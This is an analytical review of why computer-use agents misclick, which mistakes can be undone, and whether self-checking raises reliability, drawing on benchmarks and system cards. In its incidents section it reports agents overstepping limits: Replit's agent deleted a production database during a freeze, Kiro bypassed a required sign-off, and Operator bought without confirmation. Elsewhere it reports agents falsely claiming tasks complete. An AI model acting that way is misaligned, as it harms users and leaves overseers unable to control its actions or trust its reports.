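Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a browser tab that contained an unfinished draft. A misclick could easily close a tab, since the close button is only a few pixels from the title. They closed the tab and then tried to recover the draft with the browser's command for reopening closed tabs.

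| The draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft returned | Empty |
| Plain text box, page saved every change in the browser | Full draft returned | Full draft returned |
| Formatted-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty |

Opening the page's address again recovered only what the page had saved in lasting browser storage. The browsers ran under different settings, which may explain the difference between them. Still, as far as the tested recovery methods could show, clicking the close button was exactly reversible in some cases and destroyed the draft in others, even though the button looks the same in all of them.

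In other experiments, an undo procedure did not always work as labeled. Waghmare and Sufi maintain a registry that classifies 536 tools by reversibility. Tools are functions that an agent calls by name instead of clicking. The registry listed saving a version in Git, a system that tracks changes to files, as exactly restorable with a standard undo command. The command worked in the ordinary case. When the agent had been in the middle of merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent, the command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's mistake in place.

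Even a successful undo can erase work that people did after the error. In a test with four text files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased a later edit to a different paragraph in every file. A *three-way merge*, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's change. If both changes were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created by mistake left the database looking just as it had before the error, but also deleted a row that somebody had since added.

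These experiments show that such failures can happen but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims, used two to four small test files for each, and did not try to sample ordinary use.

Their review of the registry also shows how uncertain the labels are. One of the two researchers reviewed 150 of the tools and classified 148, matching the registry on 75. Of the 31 tools that the registry listed as exactly restorable, he left one in that class and moved the rest to less reversible ones. Most of his ratings began as AI suggestions that he approved in batches, so the comparison does not measure the registry's accuracy. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it.

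### Where a stray click does lasting damage

The interfaces in this table are constructed examples, and each contains a slip that a slightly misplaced click could produce.

| Interface | The slip | What decides whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| A list of files with tick boxes | The agent ticks the row below the right one, then presses Delete | A recycle bin or a backup |
| An email form with Send beside Save draft | It hits Send | What the message contains, who gets it, and whether the program delays sending |
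| A closing dialog with Save, Don't save and Cancel | It hits Don't save | An automatically saved copy |
| An invoice page with Pay now beside Review details | It hits Pay now | A cancellation period or a willing recipient |
| A sharing panel with a switch for each permission | It turns on "Anyone with the link" | Whether anyone opens the file before the agent turns the switch off |
| A Save As dialog that lists existing files | It selects an existing file and confirms the replacement | A version history |
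| A spreadsheet | It types into the neighbouring cell | Whether undo still reaches that far, and whether anyone has used the figure |

In the file list, the Save As dialog and the spreadsheet, the misclick only selects the wrong thing. The damage comes from the agent's next action, which may itself be accurate. The agent can still prevent the loss if it checks the screen before taking that action.

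A mistaken click on Send, Pay now or Don't save does the damage directly unless the software shows a confirmation dialog. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that graphical programs provide cues such as confirmation dialogs and undo, whereas some typed commands erase data immediately without system-level confirmation. But a dialog helps only if its text reveals the mistake. "Delete 1 item?" looks the same whether the selected file is right or wrong, so an agent that believes it ticked the right row will probably confirm.

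If an agent turns on file sharing by mistake, one click turns it off again, but anyone who has already copied the file still has the copy.

### Unnoticed errors that become irreversible

An unnoticed error, such as the lost running-total formula, may be easy to undo at first but become harder to undo over time. When the agent closes the program, it loses the undo history. If a colleague then adds rows, restoring yesterday's copy would erase her work. Once the accounts department reimburses the wrong total, fixing the error means asking for money back. Hu and colleagues found a median of 17 steps before an error became evident, which leaves time for some of this to happen within a single episode, although few of the errors they studied were misclicks.

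An error can also be obvious but irreversible, as when an email's "Sent" notice appears right after the misclick. Logging both the lost formula and the sent email as unrecovered errors hides this difference.

Yang and colleagues describe agents that, while following a revised plan, changed form fields next to the intended ones. The researchers do not establish whether the agents misclicked or chose the wrong fields.

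### Rules for spotting destructive clicks

If an agent could recognise dangerous clicks in advance, it could leave them until last or take more care over them. *WebOperator* uses simple rules to recognise them on websites. It counts an action as destructive if it changes anything that outlasts the current page, such as data on the server or the browser's cookies.

Before a click, the program judges the risk by the type of element. It treats links and most other elements as safe, but buttons as potentially destructive unless they have labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". Pressing Enter also counts as potentially destructive because it often submits a form. After the action, the program checks the requests that the browser sent to the website. It takes a GET request, which only fetches data, as a sign that nothing changed, and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, which normally submit,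 replace or delete data, as confirmation of a destructive action. After a confirmed destructive action, the program no longer tries to return to earlier pages and continues the search from the current one.

Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive by the later test. That is tolerable if a flag just postpones an action, but tiresome if every flag interrupts the user. The figure also doesn't show how many destructive clicks the advance rule missed. The rule could miss a sharing switch that takes effect at once, for example, because it treats ticking boxes as safe.

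"Destructive" here is also much broader than "irreversible". Adding an item to a shopping basket changes data on the server, but the agent can remove it.

In a test on 155 tasks, the success rate stayed at 51.6% when a basic search was given checkpoints and a way to handle destructive actions. It rose to 58.7%, or 11 more tasks, when the program also chose actions by type and tried safe ones first. The new selection method also changed how the program decided when to stop, so the gain may not have come from postponing destructive actions. The agent picked elements by number instead of by screen position, so the test involved no misclicks in the strict sense.

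To catch misclicks, a rule of this kind has to check the element under the pointer. If it checks only the agent's stated target, it will allow a click meant for "Save draft" that lands on Send.

### Mistakes in Operator and in incident records

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) contains a small tally of reversible and irreversible mistakes. Operator was an early browser agent that worked from screenshots, and OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

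- one email sent to the wrong recipient
- two cases of labels wrongly removed from many emails at once
- one reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- one wrong item in a food delivery order

OpenAI does not say whether misclicks caused any of these errors. The agent may have sent the email to the wrong person because it clicked the neighbouring name in a list of suggestions, or because it chose the wrong recipient. The group also combines how easily an error can be undone with how much harm it can do. A medication reminder set for the wrong date is easy to move if someone notices in time, but a missed dose may be serious.

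Five of the 13 mistakes (38%) were irreversible, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 64%. The tally covers only mistakes that caused a nuisance, so it leaves out harmless misclicks and any that the agent repaired without trouble. The irreversible share of all wrong clicks would be smaller, because it would count those too.

OpenAI's main safeguard was to have the agent ask the user before consequential actions, which it said reduced the risk by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI (2025) repeated this test in May with a newer model and reported that it asked in 94% of such cases, including every financial transaction. OpenAI did not publish a new count of mistakes.

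*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes instructions that told Operator to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, deletions and messages. This works when the agent plans to take that step. An agent that aims at "Save draft" but hits "Send" has no reason to ask first, so the confirmation rates may overstate the protection against misclicks.

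Reports of real incidents mostly describe wrong decisions. An account in the NZ Herald describes Operator buying expensive eggs without the confirmation that OpenAI's rules required. It calls the reasons unclear and criticises the agent's understanding of "cheap" and its disregard of the rule, not a stray click.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of incidents, 695 from two public databases. In two of them, coding agents acted on wrong decisions. Replit's agent deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, then reported that it had done so without permission during a freeze on changes. Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a required sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

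Misclicks may be missing from such records because they are rare, because few do enough damage to reach the news, or because nobody examined the click. Wang and colleagues classify incidents by how the interaction between person and agent broke down, and found that reports often omit details of the agent's setup. Their collection therefore can't show how many incidents began with a misclick.

### The ceiling on recovery

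Let i be the share of wrong clicks that are both harmful and irreversible. If the agent repairs a share r of all the others, its recovery rate is

c = (1 − i) · r

With r = 1, c reaches its ceiling of 1 − i, and the earlier formula for q becomes

q = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + εi)

The table uses the 5% error rate assumed earlier and treats every wrong action as a click. An episode counts as a success only if the agent finishes the task and does no irreversible harm.

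| Irreversible share i | Highest possible c | 50 steps, all other errors repaired | 318 steps, all other errors repaired | 50 steps, 80% of other errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 97% | 85% | 58% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 88% | 43% | 53% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 77% | 19% | 48% |

If only 1% of errors are irreversible, they barely change the success rate of an agent that repairs just 80% of its ordinary errors, because most of its failures have other causes. Irreversible errors account for all the remaining failures once an agent repairs everything it can.

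A success rate also counts all failures equally, although a payment to the wrong company does far more harm than an unfinished expense sheet. If i is 1% and the agent repairs everything else perfectly, about 26 in every 1,000 50-step episodes would include irreversible harm. The agent might still finish the assigned task in some of those episodes, and a test that checked only the task's result would pass them.

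The share of misclicks that can't be undone varies from screen to screen. Suppose only two of the 50 steps take place near a dangerous button, and half of the misclicks there hit it. The chance of harm over the whole episode is then about 5%, all of it from those two steps. An agent that keeps missing and retrying beside the button takes the same risk on each attempt.

Benchmarks give little information about i because many leave out the actions that would reveal it. GraceBench's return rates of 56% to 86%, for example, come from tasks that stop before any payment, order or account change. WebArena, which *WebOperator* uses, includes working copies of shopping sites, but a mistaken order there costs no money. Wang and colleagues add that the agent-safety benchmarks they reviewed do not vary whether a result can be undone.

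Yang and colleagues' benchmark is a partial exception because one of its 12 task groups concerns irreversible actions. But each group has only three tasks, which is too few to estimate a rate.

Including irreversible actions might hardly change a benchmark's average. If 1% of errors were irreversible and agents returned from 86% of the rest, the measured return rate would fall only to about 85%. To show the effect of irreversible errors, a benchmark would have to count them separately and record the harm each one caused.

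## When does self-verification raise reliability per step?

*Self-verification* is an agent's check that its action does what it intended. The agent can check before a click that the pointer is on the intended element, and after the click that the expected change has appeared.

For the first kind of check, the agent can move the pointer to the chosen position without clicking and compare the element there with the target it named. A *false alarm*, in which the check flags a correct action as an error, does little harm at this point because the agent hasn't clicked yet and only has to aim again. However, an agent that confuses two icons may confuse them again when it looks at the pointer.

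An agent that checks after clicking has better evidence than one that checks before, because the wrong icon may have opened an unexpected dialog. But a check after the click can only lead to a repair, so it doesn't help when the action is irreversible. In the earlier example where 1% of wrong clicks did irreversible harm, a check before the click that caught 80% of misclicks would cut harmful episodes from about 26 in 1,000 to about 5.

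Few studies have measured how well checks before a click work. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) tests one that uses image matching instead of a model's judgement. The system replays tasks an agent has completed before. It stores a small picture of each target, searches the current screen for it, and does not click if the match is ambiguous. In an offline test with 200 stored targets, it accepted 95.5% and located all of those exactly. With randomly rescaled screenshots, it accepted 95% and located all of those within 10 pixels of the right spot.

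The test was easy because each picture came from the same screenshot that the program searched. Most of the rejected targets had a near-duplicate on the same screen, which also makes a misclick likely. The method can't help with a button that the agent has never clicked before.

### Checking after the click

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for the second kind of check. Its system, VLAA-GUI, has a main model that chooses the actions and other components that judge whether the task is complete, break up loops and look up instructions. Before each new action, the main model must write down whether the previous one had its expected effect. The first two columns of the table below give the rules, and the third adds constructed examples of misclicks that a careless check would miss.

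| Action | Expected change | A misclick that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a button or menu | A new dialog, tab or highlight | The neighbouring button opens a dialog of its own |
| Switching a setting | A changed label, such as "Disable" instead of "Enable" | The setting below changes instead |
| Typing text | The field contains the text and the cursor has moved | The text appears in the next field |
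| Exporting or saving | A new file, a success message or a changed title bar | The file replaces a different one |

The check works only if the expected change is specific. In the expense sheet, checking that "a 40 has appeared" would miss the misclick on C2, but checking that "B2 contains 40" would catch it.

If nothing has changed, the rules require the model to wait a second and look again before doing anything else. Programs are sometimes slow to redraw, and a screenshot taken too early looks the same as one taken after a missed click. If an agent switches a setting on, sees the old label and clicks again, it switches the setting back off.

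If the same action on the same target has no visible effect twice, a component called the Loop Breaker forces the model to try another method, such as a keyboard shortcut. This helps with permanent misses.

All of these checks depend on what the screen shows. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the screen can look right when a file's contents are wrong or a save has not finished. They also recommend a separate confirmation before irreversible operations.

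### When checking does more harm than good

Let s be the share of wrong actions that a check detects and r the share of detected errors that the agent then repairs. Let f be the false-alarm rate and h the chance that a needless correction does damage. With one check per action,

unrepaired error per step ≈ ε(1 − sr) + (1 − ε)fh

The first term covers wrong actions that the agent misses or fails to repair, and the second covers correct actions that it spoils. The product sr corresponds to the recovery rate c in the earlier formula. The result is approximate because it ignores further mistakes during a repair, and it assumes the agent would repair nothing without the check.

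Suppose s and r are both 0.8, f is 0.05 and h is 0.2. For an agent with a 5% error rate, checking reduces the unrepaired error to about 2.8% per step and raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 7.7% to 25%. For an agent with a 1% error rate, the same check raises the unrepaired error to about 1.4% per step and lowers the chance of completing 50 steps from 61% to 51%. The second agent makes few errors to catch, but a false alarm is possible on almost every step.

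Checking helps if it repairs more errors than it creates, which gives the break-even condition

ε / (1 − ε) > fh / (sr)

With these numbers, the check raises reliability only if the agent's error rate is above about 1.5%. As agents get better at clicking, the same check can therefore start to lower reliability.

The value of h depends on the action. It is close to zero when an agent wrongly believes that it opened the wrong menu, because the agent just closes the menu and opens it again. For a switch, h is close to one if the agent tries to correct the supposed error by clicking again. In the expense sheet, a needless undo removes a correct fare, and the agent then has to notice that B2 is empty.

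An agent can reduce the damage by checking twice and correcting only if it finds an error both times. If the two checks were independent, s would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, but f would fall from 0.05 to 0.0025. The agent with the 1% error rate would then have an unrepaired error rate of about 0.5% per step, so checking would help it after all. The checks are closer to independent if the second uses new evidence, such as a screen that has finished loading. A model that examines the same screenshot twice may well make the same mistake both times.

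### How well do models judge a click's result?

The published measurements closest to s and f for clicks come from Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Reflection*. They showed models two consecutive phone screenshots and a description of what the action between them was meant to achieve, then asked whether it had succeeded. In half of the 1,206 cases, the description belonged to a different action, so the right answer was no. In a separate test with 420 cases, the models had to choose from several options the action that would undo a given step.

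The table's last column shows the break-even condition applied to each model's s and f, with r = 0.8 and h = 0.2 as before.

| Model | Failures detected (s) | False alarms (f) | Right undo action chosen | Error rate above which checking helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 12% | 96% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 16% | 95% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90% | 17% | 92% | 4.6% |
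| GPT-4o | 93% | 20% | 86% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69% | 17% | 77% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 14% | 90% | 5.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 51% | 26% | 48% | 11.1% |

Of these models, GPT-4o detected the most failures, but its false alarms would cancel the benefit for an agent with a 5% error rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected fewer failures but would still reduce that agent's unrepaired error rate from 5% to about 3.7%.

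Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarms would usually be false in practice. Half of the test cases were failures, but if an agent failed on only 5% of its actions, about 29% of the alarms would identify a real error. An agent that reacted to every alarm would mostly be changing actions that were already correct.

These values are only a rough guide to misclicks. The "failures" were successful actions paired with the wrong description, and a real misclick may leave a screen that looks much more like success. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better. The best agent in GUI-RobustEval had a lower s, recognising 65% of inherited errors, but those errors were of every kind and the agent had to notice them without being asked.

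Zhao and colleagues also tested whether EchoPath detects that it is on the wrong screen before it starts a replay. It rejected 39 of 50 incompatible screens and wrongly rejected 1 of 50 compatible ones, so s was 78% and f was 2%. However, telling applications apart is easier than telling adjacent cells apart.

Bu and colleagues filtered training data with two checkers that judge individual steps. One judges whether an action fits the plan, and it agreed with human annotators 88.7% of the time. The other judges whether the agent executed the action correctly, and it agreed 90.6% of the time. These rates cannot replace s and f, because if 5% of steps were wrong, a checker that approved everything would agree with the annotators 95% of the time and detect no errors.

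### Does an agent repeat its own misperception?

If a model clicks the wrong icon because it can't tell two icons apart, it may also approve the click when it checks. A value of s measured on other errors would then be too high for the agent's own errors.

Some of the evidence on clicks supports this worry. Wu and colleagues tested models on ScreenSpot, a benchmark in which a model must locate an element from an instruction. Whenever a model missed, they told it so, gave it its wrong answer and asked it to try again. A model with ordinary interface training found 83.6% of the targets on its first attempt, but only about 6% of the missed ones on its second. A similar model trained on this kind of second attempt found 19% of its missed targets on the second attempt and 30% by the third.

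Most of these misses were therefore permanent or nearly so, even though the models had a perfect outside check on their answers. But having the wrong answer in the prompt may have been part of the problem. When the first model was sampled three times without feedback, at least one answer was right for 87.2% of the targets, compared with 84.8% after two informed retries.

The test used still images, so the models never saw what their clicks did. In live use, a stray click often gives the agent evidence it didn't have before. One of the trained agents Wu and colleagues describe had to switch on an alarm but clicked the time beside the switch. When a settings dialog opened, the agent recognised the misclick and cancelled the dialog. The objection is therefore more serious for a check before the click, which has to rely on the same view of the screen unless it uses another source, such as the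 name the software gives to the element under the pointer.

The most detailed recent study of self-verification looks at agents that type commands and check complete solutions instead of single clicks. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the official test on it, so that they could compare the agent's own verdict with the test result.

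The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones. When an agent reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but when it found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. The agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected, so sr, the share of wrong solutions they both detected and repaired, was about 0.3.

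Nearly four in ten wrong solutions thus passed the agent's own check. Luo and colleagues did not examine whether this happened because the agents repeated their original misunderstanding or because they ran a weak test.

Further work after the first complete solution still raised accuracy by 25 points on average. The averages imply that about two thirds of the first solutions were wrong, so there were far more wrong solutions to fix than correct ones to break. In a follow-up with three models that the researchers had trained to verify, fewer than 2% of runs went from a correct solution to a wrong one. Single clicks are a less favourable case for self-verification because most are already correct.

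### Effects on whole tasks

Han and colleagues measured VLAA-GUI's success with and without the component that checks the result of each click. This component also keeps a list of conditions for the finished task and has a separate judge that must approve any claim of completion. The ablation removed all of these at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the check after each click, and the component prevents many kinds of failure besides misclicks. The table shows how many percentage points the component added to the success rate.

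| Main model and benchmark | Up to 15 actions | Up to 50 actions | Up to 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | −11.3 | −2.9 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | not reported | +9.1 | +9.7 |

The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across runs, and a difference of 2.9 points on OSWorld's 361 tasks is about ten tasks, so the small gains and the small loss could be noise. The large loss at 15 actions and the large gains on Windows are harder to explain as noise.

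At the 15-action limit, the checks reduced the number of tasks Gemini 3 Flash falsely declared complete from 63 to 28. But it also solved far fewer tasks, because the checks left too few actions for the work itself. The formula for unrepaired errors doesn't count the actions that checks use, so a check can pass the break-even test and still lower the success rate when few actions are available.

The Loop Breaker shows a similar pattern. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 6.2 points with a limit of 15 actions, but raised it by 4.2 points with a limit of 50 and 1.8 with a limit of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got stuck about half as often, gained 1.4 points at the two lower limits and almost nothing at 100.

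In VLAA-GUI, the same model chooses the actions and, under different instructions, judges whether the task is complete. As judge, it is told that rejecting a correct result is better than accepting a wrong one, and the program overrules any approval that contains phrases like "not sure". Even so, at 100 actions, 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks and 86% of Gemini 3 Flash's ended with a false claim of completion. This fits the idea that a model checking its own work tends to miss the same errors it missed while acting, though many of those errors may not have been visible on the screen.

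### Training agents to check

Most training data for computer-use agents consists of successful recordings, which contain few mistakes to notice. Wu and colleagues found that training on such data can weaken a model's ability to detect failures. InternVL2.5-8B detected 51% of the failures in their test before interface training and 22% afterwards. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 26% to 6%, so it had come to approve most attempts, whether they succeeded or failed. When the training included exercises in checking, undoing and trying again, the model detected 94% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 18%.

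They then trained agents to use these skills in phone apps. They created mistakes either by changing a recorded task's goal so that a correct action became wrong or by inserting a click that did nothing. On harder tasks, an agent trained without these examples succeeded 14.6% of the time, and one trained with them succeeded 23.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 34.7% when the agent also practised on its own mistakes. This last stage taught the agent both what it should have done instead of each mistake and how to respond afterwards, so some of the gain probably came from making fewer mistakes rather than noticing more of them.

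More training in checking can lower an agent's success rate. Bu and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100,000 examples each and varied the share in which the agent reflects on a mistake. The model did best with a share of 10%, solving 21.4% of OSWorld tasks. With 30%, it solved 14.8%, fewer than with no reflection examples.

Bu and colleagues attribute the fall to ineffective reflection. A shortage of ordinary examples probably explains only a small part of it. Because the total was fixed, the 30% version had 20,000 fewer ordinary examples than the 10% version. Their model improved by 15 points when the dataset grew tenfold, and at that rate the missing examples would lower the score by about two points, not 6.6.

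A plausible explanation is that a model that sees a mistake in nearly a third of its training examples learns to expect mistakes too often. That would raise f, and the agent would spend steps correcting actions that were already right. The researchers report that even their final models, trained with a 10% share, sometimes reflect too much and waste steps, but they did not measure false alarms.

Agents also learn more from corrections of agents' errors than from corrections of people's, because people and agents make different mistakes. A model trained on human demonstrations alone had a success rate of 15.3%. Training on 90,000 ordinary examples from human demonstrations and 10,000 examples of people correcting their own slips gave a rate of 16.1%. Replacing those 10,000 with corrections of errors that agents had made raised it to 18.8%.

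### The cost in time and steps

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks. After every action, GPT-4.1 compared the new screenshot with the action's goal. These checks took between 16% of the total time, in a media player, and 45%, in an image editor. If the agent would have taken the same number of steps without them, the checks made the tasks take between 19% and 82% longer.

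Checks also take longer as an episode goes on. The model receives the whole history at each step, including its earlier reflections, and late steps could take three times as long as early ones. One task took the agent 50 steps and more than 40 minutes.

Checking every action also prevents an agent from saving time by grouping actions. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out short human solutions for all 369 OSWorld tasks. The spreadsheet solutions average 13.6 actions but only 5.9 looks at the screen, because a person can, for instance, click a cell, type a formula and fill the column without looking again in between. An agent that looked after every action would need more than twice as many screenshots.

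But a check can save the steps that an unnoticed error would waste. The leading agents of 2025 took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. In a smaller test by Han and colleagues with 60 tasks, adding only checks to a basic agent raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3 and roughly tripled the number of model calls, and the agent solved about one more task. The complete system, which could also break out of loops and look up instructions, averaged 19.7 actions and solved about seven more tasks than the basic agent. Checks seem to help more when the agent can respond usefully to the errors they find.

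An agent can also save effort by checking only the difficult steps. In the earlier task, half of the steps have an error rate of 1% and half have 9%. With the values assumed earlier for s, r, f and h, checking every step leaves an average error rate of 2.8%. Checking only the difficult half takes half as many checks and leaves a lower average, 2.6%, because the agent no longer risks spoiling the easy steps.

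For irreversible actions, the size of the possible harm matters more than the error rate. Checking the pointer's position before pressing a Pay button takes only a few seconds, so it is worth doing even when the button is large and clearly labelled.

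## Do long episodes fail because misclicks accumulate?

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, as the independent-error model predicts. The model also predicts how fast success should fall with task length, so comparing success rates on short and long tasks can test it.

In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of 17 phone apps, including WhatsApp, Amazon and WeChat, and ran 19 agents on 557 tasks. Human annotators counted the steps each task needs. GPT-5 completed 43.6% of the 282 tasks that need up to 5 steps, 31.4% of the 140 that need 6 to 10, and 14.1% of the 135 that need 11 or more.

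### Success by task length

Suppose the three groups average 4, 8 and 13 steps. GPT-5's result on the short tasks then implies that it makes an error it never recovers from on about 19% of steps. At that rate it should complete 19% of the tasks in the middle group and 7% in the long group, well below what it achieved. The table shows the same calculation for three other agents.

| Agent | How it clicks | Up to 5 steps | 6–10 steps, predicted | 6–10 steps, actual | 11+ steps, predicted | 11+ steps, actual |
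|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Element number | 44% | 19% | 31% | 7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Element number | 59% | 35% | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Coordinates | 46% | 21% | 44% | 8% | 21% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Coordinates | 30% | 9% | 23% | 2% | 7% |

All 19 agents completed more tasks than predicted in the middle group, and 18 did so in the long group. The exception, AgentCPM-GUI, completed no long tasks, but the prediction for it was fewer than one.

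The average lengths are assumptions, but other plausible values lead to the same conclusion. A constant rate could explain GPT-5's 14.1% only if the long tasks were, on average, at most 2.4 times as long as the short ones. Since every long task needs at least 11 steps, the short tasks would have to average at least 4.65 steps out of a possible 5, and nearly all the long tasks would have to be exactly 11 steps long.

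The mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier would also slow the decline, but it does not explain the whole pattern. If it did, each extra step would lower success by less than the one before. For Claude Opus 4.7, however, each extra step lowers success by about 2% between the short and middle groups and by about 12% between the middle and long groups. The long tasks must therefore be harder in ways that the step count does not capture.

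One reason is that the groups contain different mixes of apps. WhatsApp tasks make up 4% of the short group and 11% of the long one, and no agent completed more than 12.5% of them. Some tasks also require more than correct clicks, so an agent can fail them without a misclick. In one, the agent has to find the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart and add up their prices. Every agent's total was too low, probably because they stopped scrolling before they had seen the whole cart.

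GPT-5 and the Claude models clicked by giving the number of a labeled element in the screenshot. They could give the wrong number, but they could not miss by a few pixels, so inaccurate coordinates can't explain why GPT-5 did worse on longer tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.6, which had to output coordinates, did about as well as GPT-5 on short tasks and better on longer ones. If inaccurate coordinates caused most of the decline, we would expect Doubao-Seed-1.6 to do worse than GPT-5 on the longer tasks. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

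The limit of 50 actions probably contributed to the decline. When GPT-5 succeeded, it used on average 2.9 times as many actions as a human. At that ratio, a task that takes a human 17 actions would use up the limit. GPT-5 reached the limit in 136 runs, over a third of its failures, and succeeded in none of them.

Feng and colleagues also manually checked every step of the failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on numerical reasoning tasks in a simulated shopping app. In 1,287 steps, they found one case where an agent misread a value on the screen. They attribute almost all of these failures to reasoning. The check looked for misread values in one app, so it does not give a misclick rate.

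### Four runs of the same task

Repeated runs test the model without comparing tasks of different lengths. If an agent had the same chance p of completing every task, four independent runs would all succeed on a share p⁴ of the tasks. Bu and colleagues report the actual share for OSWorld, with a limit of 50 steps.

| Agent | Average success | Success in all four runs | Prediction from one common chance |
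|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.2% | 24.5% | 1.5% |
| RoTS-32B | 47.4% | 33.8% | 5.0% |

If every task had the same chance of success, OpenCUA-32B would be expected to solve about five of the 369 tasks in all four runs. It solved about 57, or 15.5%. Its average success rate may come from a different set of runs, because Bu and colleagues do not mark it as one they measured themselves over four runs. That could not explain the gap, since the chance of success on each task would have to be 63% to predict 15.5%. The other two averages are marked, and the gap is just as clear for them.

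An agent's failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, so the chance of success cannot be the same for every task. This does not show what happens within a task, because very different mixtures of tasks fit the same two numbers. OpenCUA-32B might always complete 15% of the tasks and have a 22% chance on each of the others, or it might have no chance on 56% of the tasks and a 77% chance on each of the rest.

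Under the second mixture, random misclicks could cause many of the failures. If the feasible tasks take 15 steps each, an agent that fails 1.7% of steps at random and never recovers would complete them 77% of the time. Permanent misses could also help concentrate the failures, since they would recur in all four runs.

Bu and colleagues' training experiments suggest that some failures do happen by chance. They trained two versions of a small model on 100,000 examples each. One version's examples came only from attempts that started at the beginning of a task. The other's also included attempts to recover from errors, which started from agents' failed runs restored to the point of the error. The second version's average success rate was slightly higher, 19.5% instead of 18.1%, but the share of tasks it completed in all four runs rose from 8.6% to 12.1%.

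If we assume that some tasks are impossible and the rest are all equally likely to be completed, about 23% of tasks were feasible for both versions, and the chance of completing a feasible task rose from 78% to 85%. This would make sense if the recovery examples mainly helped the model avoid occasional failures on tasks it could already do. However, the difference in four-run success is only about 13 tasks, and the figures cover errors of every kind, not just misclicks.

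### Workflows that take hours

The tasks in these two benchmarks are shorter than much office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails, bank records and an earlier report. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it made one call at a time, compared with about 30 steps per task on the original OSWorld.

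The benchmark checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It reports both the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint and a partial score that gives credit for the checkpoints passed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmark results, charts full completion and keeps the partial score as additional data. The table shows some of the June 2026 launch results, with a limit of 500 steps.

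| Agent | Calls per turn | Fully completed | Partial score | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 |

The best agent had an average partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of tasks. Because a fully completed task has a partial score of 100%, the agent must have averaged only about 43% on the tasks it did not complete. The gap between the two figures is therefore not evidence that agents typically do nearly everything right and then slip once.

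The results also don't fit independent slips. If slips were independent, an agent that passed all 27 checkpoints 20.6% of the time would pass each one about 94% of the time, so its partial score would also be about 94%. Failed checkpoints must therefore cluster in particular tasks, either because the whole task was too hard or because one early mistake spoiled many later results.

The rate of full completion falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones. Each of these groups is small, since there are only 108 tasks in total.

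Length is only part of the difficulty. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning five models had an average partial score below 30%. Some of these tasks required reacting quickly or judging an edited picture or video.

### Clicking, noticing and repairing in *OSWorld 2.0*

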